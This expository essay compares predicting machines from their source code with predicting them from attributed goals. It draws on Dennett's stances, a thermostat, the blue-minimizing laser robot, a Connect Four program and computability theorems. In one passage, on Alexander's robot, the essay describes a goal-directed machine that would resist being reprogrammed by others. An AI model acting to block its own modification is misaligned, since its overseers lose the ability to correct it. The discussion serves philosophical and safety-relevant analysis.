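# Predicting a System from Its Source Code or from Attributed Goals: When Each Works

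## Two ways to predict what a machine will do

People predict what a machine will do in two ways. One is to find out how the machine works, from its wiring or its program, and follow the steps through to the output, as an engineer does when tracing a navigation program line by line. The other is to assume that the machine has a goal and some information about its situation, and work out what would serve that goal. For example, a driver who misses a turn expects a new route because they assume the device is trying to get the car to the airport.

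The second method yields a *goal description*, which derives a system's actions from a goal and beliefs attributed to it. A *rule description* states directly which action follows from each combination of input and internal state. The two often agree, but anyone relying on one needs to know when their predictions differ, which depends on the assumptions behind each.

### Three stances towards a chess computer

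In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett considered how a person playing chess against a computer might predict its next move. He distinguished three strategies, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the predictor uses the computer's actual physical state and the laws of nature to trace the input energies through the circuits until, on the hardware of 1971, type strikes paper. A predictor can foresee a malfunction only from this stance. Dennett called the full calculation "a pointless and herculean labor", though it is possible in principle. In practice, people take the physical stance towards a computer when a breakdown has one obvious cause, such as an unplugged power cord.

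A predictor taking the *design stance* needs to know how the computer is meant to function, including its program, but can ignore what the chips are made of. The predictor works out the computer's next move by following the program's instructions for responding to the move just played. The smallest working parts can be treated as strategy-generators, as multipliers and dividers, or as transistors. At any of these levels, the prediction fails if a part does not do its job.

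A predictor who takes the *intentional stance* doesn't need to know the computer's circuits or program. They attribute goals to the computer (checkmate, winning pieces and defence, weighted in some way), estimate what information it has, and work out the most rational move given the rules and the position on the board. This assumes that the machine is well designed and works as designed, so a weakness in the program will defeat the prediction, as will a breakdown. The prediction can also fail because the goals don't dictate a single best move, or because the machine is a better player than the predictor.

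Dennett admitted that predicting a chess program's moves from attributed goals is precarious, but he thought it the best method available for the strongest programs of the day, which were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design. A prediction can also be useful without identifying the exact move. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) observed that a typical position allows very many legal moves but only perhaps half a dozen with any merit. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) estimated that the intentional stance can usually eliminate ninety percent of the legal moves.

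The two stances can lead to different predictions. Suppose the program searches every line of play only four moves deep, and it can capture a pawn that baits a trap closing on the sixth move. An opponent who treats the computer as a strong player will expect it to leave the pawn alone. Someone who has read the program will correctly expect it to take the pawn. The opponent can later correct the goal description by adding that the computer does not search six moves ahead, but that is a fact about the program that thinking harder about chess would not have revealed.

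According to Dennett, no single stance is the correct one. The same person can adopt the intentional stance when playing against a computer, the design stance when redesigning it, and the physical stance when repairing it.

### What a shorter description leaves out

People predict from design instead of physics, and from goals instead of design, to save computation. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. Dennett's example of the limit is an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. Nobody can predict from its design what it will do then, so the predictor has to go back to the physics of its materials.

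Attributing goals to people saves an enormous amount of calculation. Dennett imagined a contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the path of every particle. Both observe a Mrs Gardner on the telephone. Somebody dear to her is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to calculate a great many other things to reach it, including the braking that prevents a crash at an intersection five miles away. The human never considers the intersection, so if the driver had braked later, the human's prediction would have failed, and the human could not have foreseen this from the telephone call.

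*Real Patterns* quantifies the trade-off with a picture of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, where ten black dots alternate with ten white ones to form five black bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a few dots are wrong, stating the pattern and listing the exceptions still takes fewer bits. By Dennett's definition, data contain a pattern if some description of them is more efficient than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found it. Leaving out the exceptions and sending only "bar code with 25% noise" saves more bits. The receiver of that message knows how many bars there are but can't be certain whether dot 57 is black. Shalizi's review of the essay makes the general point that a person who tolerates imperfect predictions can shorten the description further.

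A goal description omits detail, so it can be used to answer some questions about a system but not others. Dennett concedes that nobody can derive a stock trader's exact purchases from the trader's beliefs and desires, though one may be very confident that the trader will not buy utilities today. Such a description also holds only in conditions where the omitted detail doesn't affect the answer. *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) describes the practice that follows from Dennett's scheme, in which a predictor moves to a higher stance for efficiency while the predictions stay accurate and returns to a lower one when they go wrong.

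Under that practice, people drop back only after a prediction fails, which may be too late for anyone who must predict in advance.

### Where source code belongs

Dennett counted a computer's program as the impermanent part of its design, so reading source code is close to taking the design stance. The two are not identical because "design" has two senses in Dennett's writings, which Vermaas and colleagues propose to separate. In the first, the predictor assigns a function to each part and assumes that the part performs it. In the second, the predictor reconstructs what the designer intended, which means treating the designer as a rational agent with goals and beliefs. The two senses are often combined. *Making the “stance” explicit*, a forum post about explanations of AI systems, describes the design stance as explaining a system by its function or by what somebody made it to do. The post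 then warns against inferring the system's own goals from such an explanation, because the fact that researchers train a system to collect high reward does not directly imply that the system has reward as its goal.

Source code determines what a machine does, even when the programmer intended something else. Suppose the programmer of a chess computer means to value a bishop at 3 pawns but types 30. Someone who knew only the programmer's intentions would expect sensible exchanges, but a reader of the code would correctly predict that the computer will give up its queen, worth 9, for a bishop. A typing error can't make the prediction from code wrong, because the code contains the error. That prediction still assumes that the hardware carries out the instructions, so a physical fault can make it wrong.

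A program is also more specific than the behaviour it produces. A system's *policy* is the full mapping from what it has observed to what it does, whatever mechanism produces it, and different programs can share one policy. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich, 2011) retells an example of two robots that act like a woman called Mary. One robot, Ruth, has internal processes that copy Mary's, while the other, Sally, runs a program that gives the same outputs as Ruth's by a different computation. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of both robots equally well, but they may not predict how long Sally takes to respond or what errors occur in the process.

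People often make an attributed goal precise by writing it as a *utility function*, which gives each outcome, or each history of events, a number for how desirable it is. For chess, the numbers might be 1 for a win, one half for a draw and 0 for a loss. A function on histories could also subtract a little for every move played, so that a quick win scores higher than a slow one. If we also attribute beliefs to the system about what each action would lead to, we can predict that it will take the action with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

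A system's *context* is the conditions it operates in, including its sensors, its surroundings and the effects of its actions. A *proxy rule* is a rule that served a purpose in the contexts it was made for but may not in others. "Never give a queen for a rook" helps a chess player win most games, but a player who follows it will lose a game that could only be won by giving up the queen to force mate. A robot that fires a laser at anything blue also follows a proxy rule if its builder wanted to target something that just happened to be blue where the robot first worked.

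### The thermostat

The thermostat is the usual borderline case because it is about the simplest device to which anyone has seriously attributed beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) held that attributing beliefs and wants to a machine is sometimes correct, if done conservatively, and sometimes necessary to express what we know about its state. The philosopher John Searle thought this absurd. In a 1983 passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy said it had three: that it is too hot in here, that it is too cold in here, and that it is just right.

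A heating thermostat set to 20 °C can be described by a rule, "heat when the sensor reads below 20", or by a goal, "keep the room near 20". The descriptions are about equally short, and in normal use they make the same predictions. Both predict that the boiler will come on when an open window cools the room to 17 and stay off when the sun warms it to 23. Years of such records would not favour one description over the other. Their agreement depends on the air at the sensor being as warm as the air in the room, which neither description mentions.

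Now somebody puts a lit candle on the shelf beside the sensor, so the sensor reads 27 while the room cools to 14. The goal description implies that the boiler will come on, because the room is six degrees below the target. The boiler instead stays off, as the rule description implies, and the room keeps cooling.

A defender of the goal description can answer that the thermostat falsely believes the room is at 27 degrees, so it is rational for it to leave the boiler off. Dennett allows us to attribute false beliefs if a special story explains how the error arose, and the candle provides one. But the defender had to look at the sensor to know which false belief to attribute. If "what the thermostat believes" just means "what the sensor reads", the goal description will always match the rule description, but it will no longer be about the temperature of the room.

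A householder cares about the temperature of the room, and a short description of the thermostat's goal lets us predict it. From the goal, we can predict that the living room will be about 20 degrees at midnight. Predicting this from the thermostat's rule would also require knowing the boiler's output, the walls' insulation and the weather. The goal-based prediction can fail if something warms the thermostat but not the room, such as a candle placed next to it.

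### Whether predictive success is enough

For Dennett, a thermostat really has a goal if describing it as having one predicts its behaviour well. To be a believer, he writes, is to be "a system whose behavior is reliably predictable via the intentional strategy". People can choose whether to use this strategy, but how well it works is an objective matter. Dennett excludes cases where it predicts only what we already knew. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put because it wants to be at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there, but we would have chosen that belief and desire to fit behaviour we already expected.

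Jonathan Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts most of this but would not attribute goals to a thermostat. He thinks talk of goals is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which he calls the unity condition. Suppose an animal waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of some chemical in the water. One stimulus and one movement cover all the facts, so there is no need to mention wants or thoughts. If the animal instead gets food by many different movements in response to many different sights and smells, the only thing those behaviours share may be that each would be likely to bring it food, and then the goal belongs in the description. The thermostat fails the condition because one stimulus and one response cover everything it does. This criterion is more useful than Dennett's for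 predicting machines, because it can be applied before a prediction has failed.

Others hold that no pattern of behaviour, however rich, could be enough. Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could be alike in everything they do and would do, yet differ in intelligence because different processing produces the behaviour. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but, he says, has no intelligence. In the usual version, it looks its answers up in memory. By the same reasoning, a true agent would need the right inner workings, whatever its conduct. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, maintains that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) challenges the example on physical grounds. It calculates how much information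 space and time can hold and transmit, and concludes that a machine with memorised answers could converse for no more than a few seconds before a judge told it from a person. If that is right, we can infer something about a system's inner workings from long stretches of good behaviour.

Block's pair of systems poses no difficulty for prediction alone, since he stipulates that they would behave alike under every input. People who predict real systems have no such guarantee. They have observed a system in some contexts and must predict its behavior in others, where two systems that have behaved alike so far may differ. A system's inner workings matter to them as evidence about those unseen contexts, even if Dennett is right about what a belief is.

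Dennett partly accepts this. He points out that a simple thermostat could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, because its inner state has so little to do with heat. He then imagines giving it an eye that can pick out huddled, shivering people and an ear so that it can be told how cold the room is. It also knows enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and it buys its own fuel. Each addition makes the inside more complicated and ties the device more closely to heating rooms, but he finds no point at which real representation begins. If the candle is placed beside this device's sensor, the device has other evidence that the room is cold, so it may well turn the boiler on. The goal "keep the room near 20" would predict that, while no rule about a single sensor would.

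## Comparing the two predictions on simple robots

The thermostat beside a candle was one case where a goal and a rule lead to different predictions. The slightly more complicated robot in Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) provides several, and its program is still short enough to work through by hand. Alexander described it to argue that people who watch the robot will credit it with a goal it doesn't have.

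### The laser robot

The robot has a camera and a laser mounted on a turret, and its entire program is one repeated step. It moves forward a set distance and sweeps the camera across the scene, continually averaging the red, green and blue values of the pixels. If the blue value passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area of the image, and carries on.

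Someone watching the robot in an ordinary setting will see it destroy blue things and probably conclude that its goal is to reduce the number of blue objects in the world. It might be a surgical robot that burns away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a government weapon against terrorists who wear blue uniforms.

Alexander then changes the context. In one case, the robot enters a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of itself. In another, somebody puts a colour-inverting lens over the robot's camera.

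Each colour value runs from 0 to 255. Suppose the robot fires when the average blue value is above 180, and the object fills the camera's view. Suppose also that the lens turns each value *x* into 255 − *x*. Pure blue is (0, 0, 255) in red, green and blue, so the lens turns it into (255, 255, 0), which is yellow.

| Context | Blue value at the camera | Prediction from the goal | Prediction from the code | What happens |
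|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue object (0, 0, 255) | 255 | Fires | Fires | The blue object burns |
| Yellow object (255, 255, 0) | 0 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Nothing burns |
| White object (255, 255, 255) | 255 | Holds fire | Fires | The white object burns |
| Black object (0, 0, 0) | 0 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Nothing burns |
| Grey object (128, 128, 128) | 128 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Nothing burns |
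| Grey projector and blue hologram, viewed in turn | 128, then 255 | Destroys the projector | Ignores the projector, fires at the hologram | The beam passes through and the hologram remains |
| Blue object, with lens | 0 | Allows for the lens and fires | Holds fire | The blue object survives |
| Yellow object, with lens | 255 | Holds fire | Fires | The yellow object burns |
| White object, with lens | 0 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Nothing burns |
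| Black object, with lens | 255 | Holds fire | Fires | The black object burns |
| Grey object, with lens | 127 | Holds fire | Holds fire | Nothing burns |

Predictions from the code are correct in all eleven rows because, in a thought experiment with working hardware, the code determines what the robot does. Predictions from the goal are wrong in five rows.

The white object is the most worrying of the five because nobody has tampered with anything. The program checks only the blue value, which is as high for white as for pure blue. An observer who had seen the robot only among blue and grey objects would have no reason to expect trouble from white ones. A piece of white gauze filling the view would trigger the surgical robot. Whether the robot would burn the gauze depends on what the program counts as "the blue area" when it aims, which the actual code would specify but the English description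 doesn't. If it means the pixels with a high blue value, the robot would burn the gauze. If it means the pixels where blue exceeds red and green, the gauze would trigger the robot but give it nothing to aim at.

Calling the robot a yellow-minimizer once the lens is on would not help much either. It then fires whenever 255 minus the object's blue value is more than 180, so it fires at anything with a blue value below 75. That includes black, pure red and pure green as well as yellow.

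Someone who knew only the goal would also not guess that the program averages over the whole image. If a pure blue object covers a fraction *f* of the view against a black background, the average is 255*f*, which exceeds 180 only when *f* is more than about 71 percent. Against a mid-grey wall, the average is 255*f* + 128(1 − *f*), which exceeds 180 when *f* is more than about 41 percent. The robot would therefore let a man in a blue uniform come much closer against a black background than in front of a grey wall.

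### An intelligent module that controls nothing

Alexander next gives the robot a side module with human-level intelligence. The module can't read the robot's source code and learns about itself only by watching what it does, so it comes to the same conclusion as the human observers. Even after someone teaches the module exactly how a hologram projector works, the robot keeps firing at the hologram, because its program never consults the module. When the lens goes on, the module notices that it is shooting yellow objects. It may be horrified, and it can't work out why it no longer has the will to destroy blue ones.

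Someone who asked the module what the robot would do would get a sincere, intelligent answer that was wrong. Knowing that the robot contains all the information it needs about holograms would also mislead them. Reading the code would show that there is no path from the module to the laser.

Alexander told commenters that the module was a metaphor for people, whose thoughts and words he took to be by-products of the processes that determine behaviour. Some of them doubted that human thought has so little influence. One said that if this program replaced his motor cortex, he would conclude that he had lost control of his movements, not that he cared about blue. Alexander answered that when a neurosurgeon makes a patient's arm move by stimulating the brain, the patient often says he moved it because he had an itch. Another commenter pointed out that nobody claims to have chosen a knee jerk.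 The patient's answer shows that people sometimes explain their own movements wrongly, but not that their reasoning never moves them. Alexander stipulates that the robot's module cannot affect its behaviour, whereas in a real system somebody has to check whether the reasoning does.

### Whether the goal belongs to the robot or to its surroundings

In a comment on Alexander's essay, a reader called Richard argued that the robot does have a goal. He used control theory, in which a system's goal is to keep some variable at a set value. Where the robot normally works, that variable is the number of blue objects, the set value is zero, and firing the laser lowers the number. Blue objects that a laser cannot destroy are disturbances too strong for the robot to overcome, but the robot is still a control system, just as a thermostat is still one when a heat source overwhelms it.

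Alexander replied that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. He also argued that the goal can't be just another way of describing the program, since the two predict different behaviour. A robot that really had the goal of killing terrorists would stop a hacker from reprogramming it to make cars, because the change would leave more terrorists alive, whereas the laser robot would let anyone reprogram it.

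I think this dispute matters less for prediction than the two of them supposed. Whether Richard's goal holds depends on both the robot and its surroundings. It holds where only blue objects register as blue and laser fire destroys them. An observer can check both conditions before relying on the goal, and the white object and the hologram each violate one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, put the difficulty another way in the same discussion. He wrote that the robot doesn't steer the world towards any particular outcome when the context changes, because it has no model for predicting the results of its choices. This suggests giving the robot such a model.

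### A planner that acts the same way

Wei Dai, another commenter on the essay, did so. His robot has a *world model*, internal information about what would follow from its actions. The model represents the world as a flat grid of coloured cells and always predicts that a blue cell will change colour if the robot shoots it. The robot also has a utility function that counts blue cells as bad, and it uses both to choose its actions.

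When this robot meets the hologram, a blue cell appears in its grid. Its model predicts that shooting will get rid of the blue, so it shoots. The blue is still there, but the model makes the same prediction and the robot shoots again. With the lens on, yellow objects appear in the grid as blue cells, so it shoots them. If the robot marks a cell as blue whenever the camera's blue value is above 180, it will shoot white objects too.

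Wei Dai's robot plans and Alexander's doesn't, yet they can have the same policy. Knowing a system's goal isn't always enough to predict it well, even if the system really contains that goal and chooses actions to achieve it. An observer who knew that Wei Dai's robot had the goal of removing blue, but assumed that it understood holograms, would wrongly expect it to destroy the projector. The observer also has to know how crude the robot's world model is. With that knowledge, "it wants fewer blue cells and believes that shooting always removes them" predicts both robots correctly, even though Alexander's has no wants or beliefs written into it. The difference between them would appear only if somebody changed what the planner's model predicts about its laser.

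Wei Dai asked what such a robot "actually wants", given that the world is not a grid of coloured cells. One reply was that it wants to take whichever action will leave the fewest blue cells according to its current model, and that this probably doesn't match any coherent utility function over the real world. Someone who only needs to predict the robot can use the first part of that reply without settling the second.

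### Repairing the goal after it fails

A defender of the goal description could also keep the goal and add qualifications to it. Alexander considers the goal of minimizing whatever colour is "represented as blue" by the robot's present visual system, with an exception for holograms. He rejects this as overfitting, which means matching the existing data so closely that the description fails to predict new data.

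Nobody would call white "represented as blue", so the repaired goal predicts that the robot won't shoot at the white object, but it does. The clause about holograms is no better, because it allows for the robot's failure to reduce the amount of blue without predicting that the robot will shoot at the hologram every time.

Commenters on the essay had the same trouble when they tried to describe the robot by its goals. One suggested that the robot has only a small preference for shooting over not shooting when it sees blue. Another replied that a blue-tinted mirror would lead the robot to shoot itself, which would greatly reduce its future shooting. A third amended the preference to allow for that, then amended it again for a robot whose camera is indestructible but whose gun is not. This commenter finally noticed that the robot wouldn't avoid damaging its own program either, and gave up on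 describing it by goals.

A long enough utility function can fit anything a system does, so finding one that fits is not evidence of a goal. Some additions do improve predictions, however. By adding "It takes anything with a blue value above 180 to be blue," a predictor can correctly predict what the robot will do to white gauze before anyone has shown it any. This addition works because it comes from the program, which the predictor has therefore already read and could have used directly.

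### A program that does contain a goal

*Reducing Agents* (Hazard, 2018) considers a harder case, an imagined robot that has beaten you 37 times in a row at Connect Four. In this game, two players take turns dropping discs into a vertical grid, and the first to get four in a line wins. You look at the robot's source code and find that it assigns a value to winning and chooses moves by *minimax*. It looks ahead through the possible moves, assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the robot, and takes the move with the best outcome on that assumption. The robot seems as clear an example as any of a machine with the goal of winning.

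Hazard first supposes that an official committee changes the rules so that a win requires five in a line. The robot starts losing because it still tries to get four. Hazard partly concedes that this is cheating, and the example is weak. It rules out the goal "win at Connect Four, however the committee defines it", but "get four in a line first" was always a better reading of the code and still predicts what the robot will try to do.

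In the other, better example, you block the top of the board for a few seconds whenever the robot is about to drop a disc. A player who wanted four in a line would wait for you to move your hand. The robot drops the disc anyway and doesn't register that its move failed. Attributing a different goal won't fix this prediction, because the error is in the robot's beliefs. Its program has no way to represent a disc that misses the board. If the robot keeps its own record of the position, it will plan every later move for a board that doesn't exist. If it looks at the real board before each turn, it will lose one move and then play on sensibly. The goal is the same in both versions, so you need the code to know which to expect.

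Even in an undisturbed game, the goal of winning often doesn't determine the move, because several moves may lead to equally good results. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024), which analyses perfect play in several games, breaks such ties in Connect Four by choosing the move closest to the centre and, if two are equally close, the one further left. Someone who knows only the program's goal can narrow its next move to a set, but needs the code to predict which one it will play.

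Ties can also make the prediction from the goal wrong. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, confirmed by computer search that the first player in Connect Four can force a win by starting in the centre. Suppose a program moves second, searches to the end of the game, scores outcomes only as wins, draws and losses, and breaks ties towards the centre. Its opponent starts in the centre and makes no mistakes. Every move the program could make now scores as a loss, so it breaks the tie by dropping discs into the centre column until the column is full. It does this even when the opponent has three in a line and the program could block the fourth. Almost anyone predicting from the goal would expect it to block.

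A program that looked only a few moves ahead would usually block, because its search wouldn't reach far enough to show that the game was already lost. A program that scored a slow loss above a quick one, like the search Böck added to his solution, would usually block too. Whether the obvious prediction is right therefore depends on a scoring detail that a person would hardly think of as part of the goal.

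### How complex a goal description has to be

Hazard claims that unless your model of the robot as an agent is "at least as complex as the source code", he can find a context in which the model will be wrong.

This is false if complexity means the length of the code as written. A programmer can make source code as long as they like by adding instructions that never run, without making the program's behaviour take longer to describe. Connect Four is a less artificial example. Böck produced a table that records, for every position the game can reach, whether the player to move can win, draw or only lose. It took 47 hours to compute and fills 89.6 gigabytes. A search program can compute the same results as it needs them. Without the table, Böck's search program took 128 seconds to establish that the first player wins.

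A Connect Four player that looks up its moves in the table and one that searches will make the same move in every position if they break ties in the same way. The sentence "It moves to the position with the best verdict, choosing the centre and then the left if there is a tie" correctly predicts every move of both players. That sentence and the rules of Connect Four take up a few paragraphs, whereas the lookup player's program includes 89.6 gigabytes of data.

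The claim becomes true if we compare the goal description with the *shortest* program that has the same policy. Call the length of that program *K*. Suppose that a goal description of length *D*, including the attributed beliefs, predicts the robot correctly in every context. Somebody could combine it with a general procedure, of length *c*, that takes any goal and any beliefs and works out the best action. The combination would itself be a program with the robot's policy, so it can't be shorter than the shortest one:

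*D* + *c* ≥ *K*

Any goal description shorter than *K* − *c* must therefore give a wrong prediction in at least one situation. This limit applies to all of the robot's behavior, so *K* must also cover what the robot does when somebody blocks the board.

The restated claim is less alarming than Hazard's. If the policy is simple, a short goal description can be exactly right however long the code is. For something as simple as the laser robot, *K* may be smaller than *c*, and then the inequality rules nothing out. "Reduce the number of blue objects" fails for that robot because it is the wrong goal, and making it longer at random wouldn't help. The argument also doesn't show which context will produce the error or how often it will occur.

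Hazard himself asks why we shouldn't use the goal and keep the robot in contexts where the goal predicts its behavior. He agrees that we can, provided we remember that the description fails in places and try to find out where. In terms of the inequality, we need only the shortest program that matches the robot's behavior in the contexts that will occur, and that can be far shorter than *K*. If the laser robot will meet only blue and grey objects, without holograms or lenses, "it shoots the blue ones" is close to all we need. If one object in a hundred is white, the description will be right about the other ninety-nine. That may be good enough if the white objects are cardboard boxes, but not if they are nurses, because the robot will shoot them.

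### Urges and preferences

A machine's program determines what it will do in a strange context. Nobody can yet read anything equivalent for people, so Hazard uses a test that Alexander proposed in a later essay. Alexander is on a diet and feels tempted to eat a cookie in front of him. He calls this an urge and not a preference, though it would be natural to say that some part of him wants to eat cookies. His reason is that the urge isn't stable when the context changes. If there were no cookie, only a red button that would teleport one from the shop into his stomach, he would feel no urge to press it. If a green button would remove the urge, he would press it without hesitation. And if somebody took the cookie away and distracted him until he forgot about it, he wouldn't later be upset to have eaten one cookie fewer.

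His contrasting case is a boy who wants to be an astronaut. The boy would press a button that made him one. He would avoid a button that removed the wish, since then he would never become an astronaut, and he would be angry if a distraction made him miss the application deadline.

The red button matters most for prediction because pressing it would achieve the supposed goal in an unfamiliar way. Someone predicting from "he wants cookies inside him" would expect him to press it. The laser robot's situation in the room with the projector is similar, since destroying the projector would remove the blue, but the robot's program doesn't include that method.

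The other two tests require more than is needed for prediction. A Connect Four program doesn't resist having its goal deleted or get angry when it loses, but you can still predict its play very well by assuming it will try to get four in a line. Alexander's requirement that a robot with a goal should resist a hacker is too strict for the same reason. It would exclude many systems that pursue a goal flexibly within some range of contexts but have no information about their own programming. The cookie example is also weak evidence, because it is one man's report of how he would feel about hypothetical buttons, and his own story of the intelligent module gives reason to doubt such reports.

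### Adaptation-executers

The cookie is tempting because sugar and fat helped our ancestors. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992), John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, wrote that individual organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". Their reason, quoted in LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, is that natural selection can't tailor an individual organism's behaviour to the particular situation it is in. Selection favoured behaviour that worked for earlier generations, and the organism carries it out whether or not it still works.

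Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* applies this to the sense of taste. Fifty thousand years ago, sugar and fat were the scarcest important foods, and taste buds that favoured them helped people survive. A person whose goal was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie now unless they were starving. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki, people with this goal who had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. This doesn't happen because people's tastes follow a proxy rule, "prefer what is sweet and fatty", even though the context that made it useful has gone.

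It is easy to attribute the wrong goal to a system when that goal explains why the system exists. Reproductive success explains why we have taste buds, just as the wish to turn screws explains why there are screwdrivers. But a Phillips screwdriver doesn't change shape when it is used on a flat-head screw. Yudkowsky distinguishes a screwdriver's shape from its cause, which is a designer's idea, from the consequences of its existence, and from what it means to a user, who might want it as a weapon. Of these, only the shape is in the screwdriver. Similarly, Alexander says that destroying blue-uniformed terrorists was the government's goal and became a "lost purpose" once programmers had turned it into code. Anyone who predicts the robot's behavior from that purpose is predicting what the government would want it to do.

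Goals can still be useful for predicting people. A taste bud makes a person want more of the chocolate they have just eaten, but, as Yudkowsky points out, it doesn't fetch any food. The person makes a plan to get more. From "She wants chocolate", we can predict that she will try a second shop if the first is closed, which we couldn't predict from any rule about taste buds. It is a mistake to replace that goal with the one that explains where it came from.

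Alexander's later essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes minds as containing both kinds of mechanism. Evolution gave early animals fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light, and gave later ones drives, such as hunger, that they had to work out how to satisfy. Hunger led Alexander, for example, to work out that he could open a fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese, which evolution never instilled in him. He suggests that a planning part of the mind now competes with older instincts, and that the winner depends partly on fixed rules and partly on which has brought more reward in the past. He says he doesn't know how true this is, but he expects that some future AI systems may be divided in the same way.

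If he is right, predicting a person on a diet requires two descriptions. The goal of losing weight is probably a good guide to what she will put in her shopping basket, but a worse guide to what she will do when a colleague leaves a plate of cookies on her desk.

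## Predicting from the source code, and where that stops working

The laser robot's source code isn't quite enough to predict its behaviour in every scenario. In *Reducing Agents*, Hazard considers it enough, and advises using the code and forgetting about goals to predict the robot. But if somebody puts the colour-inverting lens on the camera and shows the robot a blue object, the prediction that it will hold fire depends on the program receiving a blue value of 0, a number that isn't in the code.

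### From code to prediction

A program determines what a machine does next and how its memory changes. If *s* is the machine's present internal state and *x* is the input it receives, the code supplies two functions:

action = *f*(*s*, *x*)

next state = *g*(*s*, *x*)

A predictor needs the program and its current state, and must work out which inputs will arrive before calculating what the program will do. Predicting more than one step also requires a model of the surroundings, because each action can change the next input. *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (Kaelbling and Rosenschein, 1990) therefore models a robot and its environment as two machines, each of which changes state in response to signals from the other.

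The code a predictor reads may differ from the program the machine runs. Suppose the laser robot's programmers raise the firing threshold from 180 to 200 in their copy of the code but never install the new version. Someone who reads their copy will expect the robot to ignore an object with a blue value of 190, but the robot will fire at it. A settings file that overrides the number in the code would cause the same mistake.

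A prediction from the right program can be just as wrong if it assumes the wrong state. For example, a version of the robot might average the blue values of its last ten camera frames. Suppose it has been facing a grey wall with a blue value of 128 when somebody holds up white gauze, which has a value of 255. The average is 178.8 after four frames of gauze and 191.5 after five, so the robot fires on the fifth frame. If it had been facing a black wall, the same code would have fired on the eighth, because the stored frames would have been different.

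To work out the program's inputs, a predictor has to know what the sensors do. Cameras often brighten dark pictures automatically, and a chip inside the camera may do this before the robot's program receives anything. In a dim room, the camera might raise a grey wall's reading from 128 to 190. The robot would then shoot the wall, which a predictor who had read its whole program but not the camera's manual would not expect.

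Kaelbling and Rosenschein define a variable in a machine as carrying the information in a statement if the statement is true in every possible state of the world where the variable has its current value. A blue value of 255 therefore carries the information "there is a blue object ahead" only if the possible states of the world include no white objects, no holograms and no lens. The designer decides which states to count as possible, and can be wrong.

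A predictor can do the calculation by tracing the program by hand, simulating it with a copy, or proving something about it. Tracing or simulating the program gives the answer for one sequence of inputs, while a proof can cover all of them. A camera with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel can deliver 2^7,372,800 different images, far too many to simulate the laser robot on each one. But the only instruction that fires the laser runs only if the average blue value is above 180, so a one-line proof shows that the robot never fires on any image with an average of 180 or less. When a program is too complicated to reason about in this way, as trained neural networks usually are, simulation may be the only practical choice.

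A hardware fault can make all three methods fail. In binary, 180 is 10110100. If a memory fault flips the leftmost digit, the threshold becomes 52 and the robot starts shooting at grey walls. Nothing in the source code would suggest this, and a simulation on a working computer would not reproduce it.

### What no general method can do

Two theorems rule out a tool that could answer any question about any program's behaviour.

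The *halting problem* is to find a program *H* that takes any program *P* and any input *x*, always finishes, and correctly reports whether *P* would eventually stop when run on *x*. No such *H* exists. Suppose one did. We could then write a program *D* that takes the text of a program and uses *H* to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If *H* reports that the program stops, *D* runs forever; otherwise, *D* stops. When we run *D* on its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* reports about it, so *H* is wrong.

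*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to nearly every question about behaviour. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. Such a property is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it. For any non-trivial property of this kind, no program can always finish and correctly report whether a given program has it.

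The proof turns any such checker into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether there is some input on which it outputs "fire". For any program *P* and input *x*, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs *P* on *x*, and outputs "fire" if *P* finishes. The new program outputs "fire" exactly when *P* stops on *x*, so running the checker on it would determine whether *P* stops. For another property, we pick a program *B* that has it, and the new program runs *P* on *x* and then does whatever *B* does. If *P* never stops, the new program never gives any output, so the argument works as long as a program that never gives any output lacks the property. If such a program has the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property instead.

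Both theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they don't make any particular program unpredictable. The one-line proof about the laser robot, for example, is still valid. People who need to predict programs can use several more limited methods.

One way to get a decidable question is to ask about a limited run. You can always determine whether a program will output "fire" within its first million steps on a given input by running it for a million steps. Another way is to ask about the program's text. If the text contains no instruction to fire, the robot won't fire, and a simple search can check for the instruction. Checking that the robot's intelligent module has no connection to its laser is another example of this approach.

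Programmers can also restrict themselves to programs that are easier to analyse. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) uses a small language without loops, in which every program halts. *Model checking* searches all the states that a finite-state system can reach for one that violates a requirement. Every real computer has finite memory, so this is possible in principle for any of them. But one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466, so in practice model checking succeeds only if the program reaches few of them or if many can be treated as one.

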